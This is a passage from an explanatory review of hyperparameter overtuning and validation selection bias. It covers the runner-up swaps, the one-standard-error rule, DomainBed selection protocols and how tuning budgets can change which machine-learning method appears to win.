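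Configuration 4 in the table has the lowest test error but never becomes the current choice. Test regret is the current choice's test error minus the lowest test error of any configuration tried, which in the example is 30 − 26, or 4 points.

### Results from the seven collections

The searches either were random or used a fixed grid that Schneider and colleagues treated as a random search. Most of the collections concern tabular data.

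| Collection | Models and data | Configurations per search |
|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Small neural networks, 4 regression datasets | 62,208 |
| LCBench | Neural networks, 35 classification datasets | 2,000 |
| PD1 | Larger neural networks, 18 tasks | at least 1,300 |
| reshuffling | 4 algorithms, 10 binary classification datasets | 500 |
| WDTB | Tree-based models and neural networks, 45 datasets | about 400 |
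| TabRepo | Tree-based, neural and simpler models, 175 datasets | at least 30 |
| TabZilla | About 20 algorithms, 176 classification datasets | about 29 |

Schneider and colleagues left out the 38.5% of runs in which the best choice improved on the first configuration's test score by less than 0.001 (perfect accuracy is 1), because dividing by such a small gain would make relative overtuning meaningless. Of the remaining runs, about 60% showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In 10% of the remaining runs it was above 1, which means the search ended with a worse configuration than the one it started with.

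Ten per cent of the remaining runs is about 6% of all runs. But tuning also achieved almost nothing in the excluded runs. If these are included, about 45% of searches ended with a gain of less than 0.001 or with a loss. This is surprising because the first configuration was usually a random draw. Schneider and colleagues suggest that some algorithms benefit little from tuning, or that some search spaces contain only configurations of similar quality.

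If validation scores contained no information about test scores, about 20% of searches with 500 configurations and about 40% of searches with 30 configurations would still end without overtuning by luck, after the same kind of exclusion. The observed 60% is higher, but the other 40% of searches still ended with overtuning.

The true rate of overtuning is probably somewhat lower than the measured one, because Schneider and colleagues had to estimate the true test error in the definition from finite test sets. The lowest of several noisy test errors is too low on average, for the same reason that the best of several validation scores is too good.

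Overtuning also varied greatly between collections. FCNet had almost none, and LCBench and PD1 had very little. In TabRepo and the reshuffling collection, more than half of the runs showed overtuning, and relative overtuning exceeded 1 in more than 15%. The pooled percentages weight every run equally, so they mostly describe collections with many runs, such as the reshuffling collection, which has 14,400 runs compared with FCNet's 16. FCNet had by far the longest searches, so trying many configurations is not enough to cause overtuning.

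### Dataset size, metric, algorithm and validation method

To separate the causes, Schneider and colleagues analysed the reshuffling collection, which came from a balanced experiment by Nagler and colleagues (2024). Each search tuned one of four algorithms on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples: Elastic Net (a linear model), XGBoost or CatBoost (which both combine many decision trees), or Funnel MLP (a neural network).

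The searches also differed in how they computed the validation score. Holdout trains on 80% of the examples and validates on the other 20%. Five-fold cross-validation divides the examples into five parts, validates on each part after training on the other four, and averages the scores. The experiment also included five holdout splits and five repeats of five-fold cross-validation.

Schneider and colleagues fitted one statistical model for the odds that overtuning occurs and another for its relative size when it does. The following table shows their coefficients as multipliers. The baseline is Elastic Net with 500 examples, accuracy as the metric and a single holdout split.

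| Change from the baseline | Odds of overtuning | Relative size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five holdout splits | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| Log loss as the metric | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| ROC AUC as the metric | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
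| Funnel MLP | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost | × 5.0 | × 15 |

More data and more validation splits make overtuning less frequent and smaller, as one would expect if noise causes it. Compared with accuracy, log loss (how much probability the model gave to the right answer) and ROC AUC (how well it ranks positive examples above negative ones) make overtuning more frequent but smaller. One likely reason it is less frequent with accuracy is that accuracy changes in steps. With 100 validation examples, accuracy can only move by whole percentage points, so many configurations tie and the current choice changes less often.

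The multipliers for the tree-based models are large partly because relative overtuning divides the loss by the gain from tuning. If an algorithm has little to gain from tuning, even a small loss is a large fraction of that gain. Test regret is not divided by the gain, and it puts the algorithms in a different order. Funnel MLP had the highest test regret, 1.2 points above Elastic Net, compared with 0.7 points for CatBoost and 0.4 for XGBoost (a point is 0.01 on the metric's scale).

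In WDTB and TabZilla, too, neural networks showed more overtuning than boosted trees. Researchers often use such collections to compare the two, so part of the trees' lead in those comparisons could come from poorer selection among network configurations. The records do not measure how large that part is.

### Bias from selection and bias from an adaptive search

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, had already described the problem without defining a measure of it. As Schneider and colleagues recount, Cawley and Talbot showed on synthetic data that test performance can get worse while validation performance is still improving. On real data, they compared two versions of kernel ridge regression and found that the more flexible one, which had more hyperparameters to tune, could score better in validation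 but worse on test data.

Their best-known recommendation is nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole search inside each training portion and scores the result on data the search never used. This corrects the reported score but does not stop the search from choosing a worse configuration.

Many practical searches learn from earlier scores, although neither the seven collections nor the argument about the best of many noisy scores requires this. Bayesian optimization, for example, fits a model to the validation scores so far and uses it to propose the next configuration. If some early scores were high by chance, the proposals can drift towards configurations that suit the particular validation set.

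Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured this drift separately from ordinary selection bias. They ran random search and Bayesian optimization 100 times each on 64 datasets, with 250 configurations per search. Each configuration specified a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters.

They averaged the gap between validation and test scores over all the configurations proposed at a given step, including those never chosen, so selection cannot affect the average. In random search this average should stay near zero throughout, so a rise during Bayesian optimization must come from the adaptive proposals.

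There was a significant rise on 25 of 29 binary classification datasets and 16 of 19 datasets with more classes, but on only 3 of 16 regression datasets. On one dataset with a single holdout set, the last configurations that Bayesian optimization proposed had an average gap of about 0.8 points of accuracy, compared with 2.2 points for the configuration finally chosen. Adaptation therefore accounted for very roughly a third of the gap, and selection for most of the rest.

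Although Bayesian optimization had the larger gap, it still chose configurations with better test scores than random search did. Schneider and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reshuffling records, where two versions of Bayesian optimization made overtuning slightly more frequent but reduced its relative size by about a quarter. One of them, HEBO, also lowered test regret by 0.2 points.

A smaller experiment with language models gave a different result. Agbaria (2026), in *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, ran 480 searches of 30 configurations each on four models with 2 million to 33 million parameters. Bayesian optimization ended with more overtuning than random search on both tasks. The overtuning was small, averaging 0.04 points of accuracy on a task with 8,980 validation examples and 0.28 points on one with 1,257.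 The experiment covered only two tasks and used short searches, so it is weak evidence against the pattern in the larger records.

### Remedies

Validation noise causes overtuning, so a less noisy validation score should reduce it. In the reshuffling records, increasing the data from 500 to 5,000 examples lowered test regret by 1.0 point. Compared with a single holdout split, five-fold cross-validation lowered regret by 0.58 points and five separate holdout splits lowered it by 0.54. Both require five training runs per configuration. Repeating the cross-validation five times requires 25 runs and lowered regret by only another 0.15 points.

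Larger validation sets reduce the adaptive part of the bias less than the rest. Schröder and colleagues found that with 100 validation examples, the gap was 1.1 times as large after Bayesian optimization as after random search. With 5,000 examples, it was 3.3 times as large, because the gap after random search had shrunk much more.

Reshuffling is a remedy that takes less compute, because it still needs only one training run per configuration. It draws a new random split for each configuration, so no single validation set influences the whole search. Nagler and colleagues had reported that it helps, and Schneider and colleagues confirmed this for searches that used a single holdout split and ROC AUC. In those searches, it reduced the odds and relative size of overtuning by about 23% and lowered test regret by 0.57 points. Across all settings, however, it made overtuning slightly more frequent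 and larger.

Using a new split for each configuration also increased meta-overfitting by 5.5 points in the setting where it helped. Configurations scored on different examples no longer share the same noise, so the best validation score overstates true performance by more. By the same reasoning, the ranking should get worse, yet the chosen configurations were better. Nagler and colleagues attribute the improvement to hedging. With a fixed split, the same lucky examples can raise the scores of a whole group of similar configurations, whereas new splits make it less likely that the whole group benefits at once.

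The benefit did not appear in image classification. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Buturović, 2026) compared a fixed holdout split, reshuffled splits and five-fold cross-validation on chest X-rays, skin lesions and small everyday photographs. Each search on the medical images used an adaptive method to try 50 configurations. Buturović then retrained the final model on all the development images and scored it on a separate test set.

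| Chest X-rays used for development | Reduction in the gap between validation and test AUC | Gain in test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.051 |
| 300 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

The table shows the benefit of cross-validation over a fixed split for one of the two network designs. On skin lesions, the gap shrank by similar amounts, but test AUC changed by less than 0.01 at every size. On the photographs, all three procedures predicted test AUC almost perfectly. Cross-validation made the reported score much more accurate but rarely produced a noticeably better model, and it took about five times as much training. Reshuffling gave a less accurate score than the fixed split in 11 of 12 medical comparisons and did not reliably improve the final model.

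Another option is to stop the search early. Schneider and colleagues tested a rule that stops HEBO when the possible improvement becomes small relative to the noise. The rule reduced overtuning, but it worsened the final test score almost as often as it improved it. Low overtuning is not in itself a sign of a good search, because a search with only one configuration has none. Some researchers instead keep the full search and choose a configuration ranked below the top.

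### Why cross-validation may not separate the top two

Researchers also use cross-validation to calculate confidence intervals for the difference between two models. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, proved that the usual justification for these intervals can fail when the models differ only slightly in a hyperparameter. The winner and the runner-up often differ in this way.

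Their main example is the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to zero. The strength of the penalty, λ, is a hyperparameter. Let n be the number of training examples. Let γ measure how much the loss on a new example typically changes when one training example is replaced by another, apart from any change in the average loss. Let σ² be the variance of the expected loss across test examples. The usual theory guarantees accurate intervals if this ratio goes to zero as n grows:

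r = nγ / σ²

The argument compares r for one Lasso model with r for the difference between two:

1. For one model, σ² stays above a positive constant because some examples are always harder to predict than others. γ shrinks faster than 1/n, so r goes to zero and the interval is accurate in large samples.
2. For two models with penalties λ and λ + δ, the predictions become almost identical as n grows. The variance σ² of the difference in loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n².
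3. The γ of that difference shrinks no faster than 1/n^2.5.
4. The ratio r for the comparison therefore grows at least as fast as √n.

Each model is stable, but the difference between them is so small that changes in the training data still matter relative to it. With more data, the effect of these changes grows relative to the difference. The proof assumes a simple setting with a linear relationship, normally distributed data and at least one coefficient that is exactly zero. It also assumes that λ grows no faster than √n and that δ stays roughly constant.

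An interval may still be correct when the ratio grows, but the guarantee no longer holds. In simulations, Bayle and colleagues found that intervals for the difference between two Lasso models contained the true value far less often than they should. A cross-validation interval that excludes zero is therefore poor evidence that the winner beats a similar runner-up. A large separate test set is a safer way to compare two trained models.

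### From earlier choices to the runner-up

The overtuning figures don't measure the effect of replacing the winner with the runner-up, because they compare the winner with earlier choices in the search, which may not include the runner-up. The runner-up was once the current choice only if it was tried before the winner, which happens half the time in a random search. Otherwise it never enters the calculation.

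In the four-configuration example, replacing the winner with configuration 4 lowers the test error by 4 points, although overtuning is only 2 points. Overtuning would also have been 4 points if configuration 4 had come before configuration 3, because overtuning depends on the order of the search and the result of a swap does not.

Even when the runner-up was an earlier choice, the overtuning may come from a different one. A random search with 500 configurations makes about seven successive choices on average, and only the last of those before the winner can be the runner-up. If the runner-up came before the winner and the search shows no overtuning, replacing the winner with it cannot improve the test score, but the records do not show how much the score would fall.

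A method can't gain more from a swap than its test regret, because regret compares the winner with every configuration in the search, including the runner-up. For Funnel MLP with 500 examples, accuracy as the metric and one holdout split, the fitted model gives an average regret of 2.3 points, compared with about 0.5 points with 5,000 examples and repeated cross-validation. The average gain from a swap must be smaller, since the runner-up is rarely the best of 500 configurations on the test set.

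None of these figures shows how often a swap would reverse the order of two methods. If poor selection lowers both methods' scores by one point, their order stays the same. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, includes a related check that also looks at one model at a time. It flags searches in which going beyond a limit of 25 configurations improved the validation score but worsened the test score.

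Schneider and colleagues did not report how one method's lead over another changes when the runner-up replaces the best tuned configuration. This calculation would need no new training, because the seven collections already contain validation and test scores for every configuration. For any two methods tuned on the same dataset, a researcher could find the runner-up in each search and recalculate the lead with its test score.

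## Choosing a lower-ranked configuration on purpose

A few selection rules deliberately choose a configuration ranked below the one with the best validation score. They are the closest published equivalent to replacing the best model with the runner-up, so experiments with them show how that replacement affects the test score.

These rules should not help if true quality and noise are both normal and every score is equally noisy, because the shrinkage formula, m + α(v − m), then always gives the top-scoring configuration the highest expected quality. Choosing a lower-ranked configuration makes sense only if one of those assumptions fails, if the validation data differ from the data the model will later be used on, or if the researcher wants something besides accuracy, such as a simpler model.

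When some scores are noisier than others, a lower-scoring configuration can be the better choice. Suppose true quality averages 80 with a standard deviation of 1. Configuration A scores 84 with noise of 2 points, so α is 0.2 and its expected true quality is 80.8. Configuration B scores 83 with noise of 1 point, so α is 0.5 and its expected true quality is higher, at 81.5.

### Ng's percentile rule

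*Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation Data* (Ng, 1997) argues for deliberately choosing a model with a higher validation error when the validation data are partly corrupted and there are many candidates. Suppose 10 of 100 validation examples carry the wrong label. A perfect model scores 90%. A model that scores 95% must agree with at least five of the wrong labels, so it is wrong about at least five examples. In a long search, some configurations will score this high by chance.

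Ng's algorithm, LOOCVCV, estimates how many configurations a researcher can compare before the comparison starts to do harm. In outline, it works like this:

1. Set aside one validation example and rank all the configurations on the rest.
2. Calculate the expected error on that example if someone drew n configurations at random and kept the best-ranked one.
3. Repeat this for every validation example and average the results, which estimates the true error of a best-of-n search.
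4. Find the n with the lowest estimated error and convert it to a percentile of the full ranking.

The best of n random draws lies on average 1/(n + 1) of the way down the full ranking. If the estimated error is lowest at n = 9, the matching position is one-tenth of the way down, or about tenth place out of 100.

In Ng's experiments, LOOCVCV consistently beat choosing the lowest validation error. But *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* notes that those experiments used noisy synthetic data, and that with less noise LOOCVCV can be too conservative and do worse than simpler rules. The quadratic loss surface described earlier gives a rough estimate of how many points a lower-ranked choice gives up. In a noiseless search of 100 configurations, with two effective hyperparameters and scores spread over 5 points, the winner is on average 0.05 points short of the optimum and tenth place is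 0.5 points short.

The algorithm also needs a metric that is an average over single examples, such as accuracy but not ROC AUC. It assumes that configurations are drawn independently, so it suits random search but not adaptive methods.

Bayesian optimization offers another way to avoid choosing a configuration that scored well by luck. It fits a model that smooths the validation scores across neighbouring configurations, and the researcher can choose the configuration with the best smoothed score. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Lévesque (2018) tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets and found that choosing this way could improve test performance. Choosing the final configuration on separate held-out data made performance worse, because it left less data for the search.

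### The one-standard-error rule

The best-known rule of this type came from work on classification trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with more leaves (end points) can fit finer detail, including noise. In *rpartXse*, the documentation for a function that grows such trees, Torgo defines the rule as choosing the smallest tree whose estimated error is less than B + x × SE, where B is the lowest estimated error and SE is the standard error of that estimate. The value of x is usually 1.

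Consider five trees scored by five-fold cross-validation:

| Leaves | Validation error | Rank | Below 21.06%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.1% | 5 | no |
| 6 | 21.6% | 4 | no |
| 12 | 20.9% | 3 | yes |
| 25 | 20.2% | 1 | yes |
| 50 | 20.5% | 2 | yes |

The 25-leaf tree has the lowest mean error, 20.2%. Its errors on the five folds are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 23%, with a standard deviation of 1.92 points and a standard error of 1.92/√5 = 0.86. The threshold is therefore 20.2 + 0.86 = 21.06%. Three trees are below it, and the rule selects the simplest, which has 12 leaves. The runner-up has 50 leaves, so the rule does not select it either.

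Users sometimes apply each tree's own standard error instead of the best tree's. r.otasuke (2008), answering a question on a mailing list for the statistical software R, pointed to page 80 of *Classification and Regression Trees* (Breiman, Friedman, Stone and Olshen, 1984), which uses the best tree's standard error. The difference is usually small.

The size of the standard error matters more, and the formula often estimates it poorly. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) compared the formula's estimates with the true variation across repeated simulations and found that they were sometimes more than double the true value and sometimes less than half. The formula treats the folds as independent, but their training sets overlap. In the example, if the true standard error were 0.43, the threshold would be 20.63% and the rule would keep the 25-leaf tree. If it were 1.72, the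 rule would select the 6-leaf tree.

The same simulations tested the rule on the Lasso, where a stronger penalty gives a simpler model. Compared with choosing the minimum validation error, the rule was usually better at finding which variables mattered, but it often predicted worse. One likely reason is that the rule uses the standard error of a single score, when the choice depends on the noise in the difference between two scores. In this example, if the noise in two trees' scores has a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is only 0.38 points. The 12-leaf tree scores 0.7 points worse, nearly twice that standard error, so it probably is a worse predictor, even though the rule treats it as close enough.

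### DomainBed and the choice of selection rule

Validation scores are less trustworthy when the test data come from a new domain. In domain generalization, researchers train a model on several source domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on a target domain excluded from training, such as sketches. They have no validation data from the target, so they must choose hyperparameters using source data.

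Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed that the way researchers make this choice can decide which method wins. They built a test suite called DomainBed and compared nine training algorithms on seven image datasets. For each algorithm and target domain they drew 20 configurations at random, then chose one by each of three rules:

- **Pooled source validation** keeps the configuration with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from all the source domains together.
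- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains on all but one source domain, measures accuracy on the omitted one, repeats this for each source and averages the results.
- **Oracle selection** uses validation data from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, but it shows how much better selection could be.

They repeated the whole study three times with new configurations, data splits and initial weights, so that no comparison depended on one lucky search. They trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy on the target domains for four of the nine algorithms.

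| Algorithm | Pooled source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

ERM (empirical risk minimization) is ordinary training on all the source data. IRM, CORAL and MMD try to learn features that work the same way across domains. IRM trails ERM by 1.0 point under pooled validation and leads it by 0.3 points under oracle selection. CORAL is the best of all nine algorithms under pooled validation, and MMD is the best under the other two selection rules. Kendall's tau between the pooled and oracle rankings of the nine algorithms is only 0.23.

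IRM's reversal depends on one dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the link between an image and its label changes across domains. Oracle selection raises IRM's accuracy there from 51.8% to 70.2%, but ERM's only from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM trails ERM by an average of 1.8 points even with oracle selection. Most other differences in the averages are small, and no algorithm beats ERM by more than a point under any selection rule.

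Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a stated selection method. Later researchers adopted their protocol, sometimes with much shorter searches. *PGrad* (2023) calls pooled source validation the popular setup and uses it with two random configurations per domain, repeating the search three times. With only two configurations, the runner-up is also the worst. Even if both are equally good, their validation scores differ on average by 1.13 times the standard deviation of the noise.

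### A replacement rule fixed in advance

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether replacing the configuration that did best on pooled validation data with one that is more robust across source domains improves accuracy on a new domain. Zaveri retrained both configurations and scored them on the new domain. The test used only one training method, so it shows how much the replacement changes that method's score, but not whether a win over another method would survive.

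In a preliminary experiment, Zaveri ran searches that scored configurations by a mixture of their average and worst accuracy on held-out source domains. Target accuracy was 0.12 points lower on images and 0.34 points lower on product reviews than with pooled validation under the same search method. Only the drop on reviews was clearly distinguishable from zero.

The main study used a fixed pool of 64 configurations, which varied the learning rate, weight decay and four other hyperparameters of a ResNet-18 image classifier. Zaveri first measured the target accuracy of all 64 on two datasets, VLCS and Office-Home, and used the results to design a rule:

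1. Rank the 64 configurations by pooled source validation and keep the top 16.
2. For each of the 16, train with one source domain left out, measure accuracy on that domain, and repeat for every source.
3. Subtract the standard deviation of these accuracies from their mean, and average the result over three random seeds.
4. Choose the configuration with the highest result.

A configuration with accuracies of 80, 82 and 84% on the omitted domains scores 82 − 1.6 = 80.4. One with 76, 84 and 92% has a higher mean but scores 84 − 6.5 = 77.5, so the rule selects the first.

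Zaveri then froze the rule and applied it to two datasets not used to design it. TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and SVIRO contains synthetic images of the rear seats of ten car models. Each location or car model served once as the target, which gave 14 cases. In each case, Zaveri retrained the pooled winner and the replacement on all the source data with the same five random seeds. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

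| Target | Pooled winner | Replacement | Change in points | Seeds favouring the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TerraIncognita* | | | | |
| Location 100 | 30.8% | 30.1% | −0.66 | 3 of 5 |
| Location 38 | 20.4% | 23.2% | +2.73 | 5 of 5 |
| Location 43 | 23.0% | 23.1% | +0.09 | 3 of 5 |
| Location 46 | 22.0% | 21.6% | −0.38 | 2 of 5 |
| *SVIRO* | | | | |
| A-Class | 99.0% | 98.7% | −0.26 | 0 of 5 |
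| Escape | 98.6% | 98.0% | −0.65 | 0 of 5 |
| Hilux | 96.9% | 97.0% | +0.15 | 4 of 5 |
| i3 | 85.9% | 85.8% | −0.13 | 4 of 5 |
| Lexus | 98.2% | 98.1% | −0.07 | 4 of 5 |
| Tesla | 97.4% | 96.8% | −0.63 | 2 of 5 |
| Tiguan | 84.3% | 85.3% | +1.03 | 3 of 5 |
| Tucson | 95.2% | 97.8% | +2.55 | 4 of 5 |
| X5 | 93.7% | 89.4% | −4.27 | 1 of 5 |
| Zoe | 95.5% | 95.3% | −0.23 | 2 of 5 |

The replacement gained 0.444 points on average on TerraIncognita, with two wins and two losses. On SVIRO, it lost 0.251 points on average, with three wins and seven losses. The average change was +0.097 points (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960) with the two datasets weighted equally, and −0.05 points with the 14 targets weighted equally. The result does not show that the rule helps or that the two configurations are equivalent, because the interval includes both gains and losses of more than half a point.

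All 14 replacements were more robust than the pooled winner by the rule's measure, but only five did better on the target. Seed noise makes the individual cases hard to interpret. The standard deviation between seeds for the same configuration was typically 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO, and in 11 of the 14 cases, which configuration did better depended on the seed.

### How far down the ranking to go

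Zaveri also split the 14 cases by the replacement's original rank in pooled validation:

| Original rank of the replacement | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 to 16 | 0 | 6 |

This pattern is weak evidence that small steps down the ranking are safer than large ones. Zaveri made the split after seeing the results, and there are only 14 cases. If rank made no difference, all five wins would fall in the upper group about 3% of the time, but that calculation assumes a cut at rank 8 chosen in advance. The cases also overlap, because targets in the same dataset share source domains.

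A rule that considered only the top eight configurations would keep the five wins and three losses, but it would have to choose new replacements in the six cases where the original rule went further down the ranking. Zaveri tried this in a later comparison of shorter lists, which covered all four datasets and 22 targets. The robustness measure stayed the same.

| Candidates considered | Average change in points | 95% interval | Wins, ties, losses |
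|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | −0.24 | −0.79 to +0.34 | 5, 11, 6 |
| Top 4 | −0.21 | −0.82 to +0.45 | 7, 6, 9 |
| Top 8 | −0.37 | −1.01 to +0.28 | 8, 4, 10 |
| Top 16 | +0.09 | −0.40 to +0.59 | 9, 0, 13 |

The top-eight rule had the worst average of the four, so the split by rank did not lead to a better rule. This comparison was exploratory too, because Zaveri already knew the earlier results on all four datasets.

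The top-two rule is the closest to a runner-up swap. It replaces the winner with the runner-up only when the runner-up is more robust across source domains, which happened for 11 of the 22 targets. The runner-up did better on five and worse on six. The average loss comes entirely from VLCS, where the rule lowered the score by 1.86 points. The other three datasets had an average gain of 0.30 points, calculated from the published figures.

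Changes of this size are as large as many of the leads in DomainBed, where CORAL beat ERM by 0.2 points under pooled validation. The comparison is rough, because Zaveri used a smaller network, trained it for 200 updates and froze most of its layers. Even so, a 0.2-point lead in this field could easily depend on which of two good configurations the researcher kept.

The complete results for VLCS and Office-Home help explain why the top of the ranking is unreliable. Pooled validation ranked the 64 configurations well, with average rank correlations with target accuracy of 0.81 and 0.94. But the configuration it ranked first was on average 0.94 points worse on the target than the best one. A validation score can separate good configurations from bad ones and still put the best few in the wrong order. Choosing by the leave-one-domain-out average alone led to a larger shortfall of 2.06 points.

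### Stability across resampled validation data

Another approach is to remove unreliable configurations before the search begins. In *Beyond Foundation Models*, Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026) developed PriorTune, which does this for models of tabular data. They trained 4,000 configurations on 4,000 synthetic datasets and used the results to pick a shortlist. On a new dataset, the researcher trains only the shortlisted configurations and keeps the one with the best validation score, as usual.

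An invented example in their paper shows why a single validation score is a poor guide. On one dataset, configuration C has a validation error of 95 and configuration B has 96, so C ranks first. On the test set, C has an error of 97 and B has 96. A different sample of validation examples could have ranked B first.

PriorTune therefore draws 16 samples of the validation rows, with replacement, for each synthetic dataset. For each sample, it finds the configuration on the candidate list that does best on validation, then compares its test error with the result from a random list of the same length. A configuration that often wins on validation but does poorly on the test set lowers the list's score, so it is unlikely to be included.

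To measure how much the resampling helps, Chistyakov and colleagues built lists from 3,000 of the synthetic datasets and tested them on the other 1,000, repeating this 200 times. With one validation sample and one random comparison list, the chosen lists' win rate against random lists was 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points lower than with 16 of each. Resampling only the validation rows recovered 60% to 84% of that difference.

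These experiments show that the list of configurations affects a method's place on a leaderboard, though they did not swap the winner for the runner-up on any dataset. On BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 real datasets, three of the four models gained 5 to 28 Elo points overall from using PriorTune's list instead of a random one. (Elo is a rating based on wins and losses, and a lead of 28 points means winning about 54% of contests.) The fourth, LightGBM with automatically constructed features, gained in every category of datasets. The other three did worse than with random lists in some categories, most often where the test data came from different groups or later periods than the training data. Resampling validation rows cannot reproduce such changes, because every resample comes from the same source as the original.

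## When the winning model depends on how many configurations were tried

A method's rank can also depend on how long its researchers searched for good hyperparameters. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) demonstrated this early on in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, using models that predict the next word or character of a text. They retuned the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design from 1997, and two newer designs with better published scores. These were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates.

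The usual measure for word prediction is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, earlier papers had reported 62.4 for NAS, 65.4 for the RHN and 69.0 for a well-regularized LSTM.

Melis and colleagues tuned all three designs with Vizier, Google's adaptive tuning service. The search varied the learning rate, the weight decay, how the weights were divided between word representations and the rest of the network, and three or four rates of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). It took about 1,500 configurations for a four-layer LSTM. The table gives test perplexities on the Penn Treebank and on Wikitext-2, which is about twice as large.

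| Dataset and number of weights | LSTM, best depth | LSTM, second-best depth | NAS | RHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 10 million | 59.6 | 60.1 | 62.7 | 63.5 |
| Penn Treebank, 24 million | 58.3 | 59.5 | 59.7 | 62.2 |
| Wikitext-2, 10 million | 69.1 | 70.7 | 75.9 | 79.5 |
| Wikitext-2, 24 million | 65.9 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 75.6 |

The LSTM now came first in all four comparisons. On a third dataset, Enwik8, which tests character prediction, the LSTM tied with the RHN, and NAS came last.

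Melis and colleagues tuned LSTMs with one, two and four layers but only one depth each of NAS and RHN, so the LSTM had three chances to do well. The second column of scores shows the effect of swapping the LSTM depth that had the best validation score for the runner-up. The LSTM's lead over NAS falls from 1.4 points to 0.2 for models with 24 million weights on the Penn Treebank, while every other lead in the table stays at 2.6 points or more. This swap is coarse because each depth's score still comes from the best configuration in its own search. The paper doesn't give test scores for the second-best configuration within a depth.

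To measure noise, Melis and colleagues retrained the best configurations with different random seeds. Scores varied by about 0.4 points on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2, and they concluded that a difference of 1.0 is reliable. The winners' original validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the retrained copies. If all 1,500 configurations had been equally good, the best score would have been more than three standard deviations better than average by luck alone, so most of the winners' advantage was real.

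Melis and colleagues also tested settings close to the best one for a four-layer LSTM. Most came within 3.0 points of the best perplexity, so a lead of 1 or 2 points can depend on precise tuning. They estimated that a simple grid search would need nearly 8,000 configurations to get within 3.0 points. This estimate is too low, since five values for each of six hyperparameters give 5⁶, or 15,625, configurations.

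They attribute the old ranking to researchers tuning a new design while developing it and giving the baseline less attention. Retuning improved the published RHN score by 3.2 points and the LSTM score by 10.7. On Wikitext-2, a one-layer LSTM with 24 million weights scored 76.3 with hyperparameters tuned for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with ones tuned for Wikitext-2. The 10.4-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst designs of that size.

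Weakly tuned baselines are still common. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks of linked data. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method scored significantly worse than another paper had already reported for it. This figure probably overstates the problem, because a paper contributes about 31 results on average, Ritzert did not correct for making so many comparisons, and the best of several published scores partly reflects luck. Still, the problem can affect whole lines of research. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compared systems that work out which words in a text refer to the same thing. With the same underlying language model and hyperparameter search space, the newest system of its type led the oldest by only 0.5 points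 on the main benchmark.

### A winner that changes after about ten configurations

A model that wins after a long hyperparameter search may lose after a short one. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) compared logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a convolutional neural network (CNN) on sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. They tried 50 random configurations of each model. The best CNN had a validation accuracy of 40.5% and the best logistic regression 39.8%, so the usual comparison of best results would favour the CNN. But with fewer than about ten configurations each, logistic regression was better on average.

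The result also depends on whether researchers measure the budget in configurations or in training time. One logistic regression took 1.56 seconds to train on an ordinary processor, and one CNN took 39 seconds on a graphics card. A researcher could train two CNNs in the 78 seconds needed for all 50 logistic regressions.

In a second experiment, Dodge and colleagues measured the budget in training time and found two changes of winner. They compared three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier:

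- Below about 2 hours, simple word vectors called GloVe did best.
- Between about 6 hours and 1 day, it was best to add ELMo, a pretrained language model, and leave its weights fixed.
- With much larger budgets, such as 10 days, it was best to train ELMo's weights as well.

An earlier paper had concluded that keeping ELMo fixed was preferable, which Dodge and colleagues could reproduce only in the middle range.

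### Calculating expected validation performance

Dodge and colleagues did not repeat searches of every length to find these crossings. They used a quantity called expected validation performance, the average best validation score from a search of n configurations, and estimated it for every n from one longer search. The calculation needs N recorded validation scores from a random search, where N is at least n:

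1. For any score v, find the share of the N scores that are at most v. This estimates the chance that one random configuration scores at most v.
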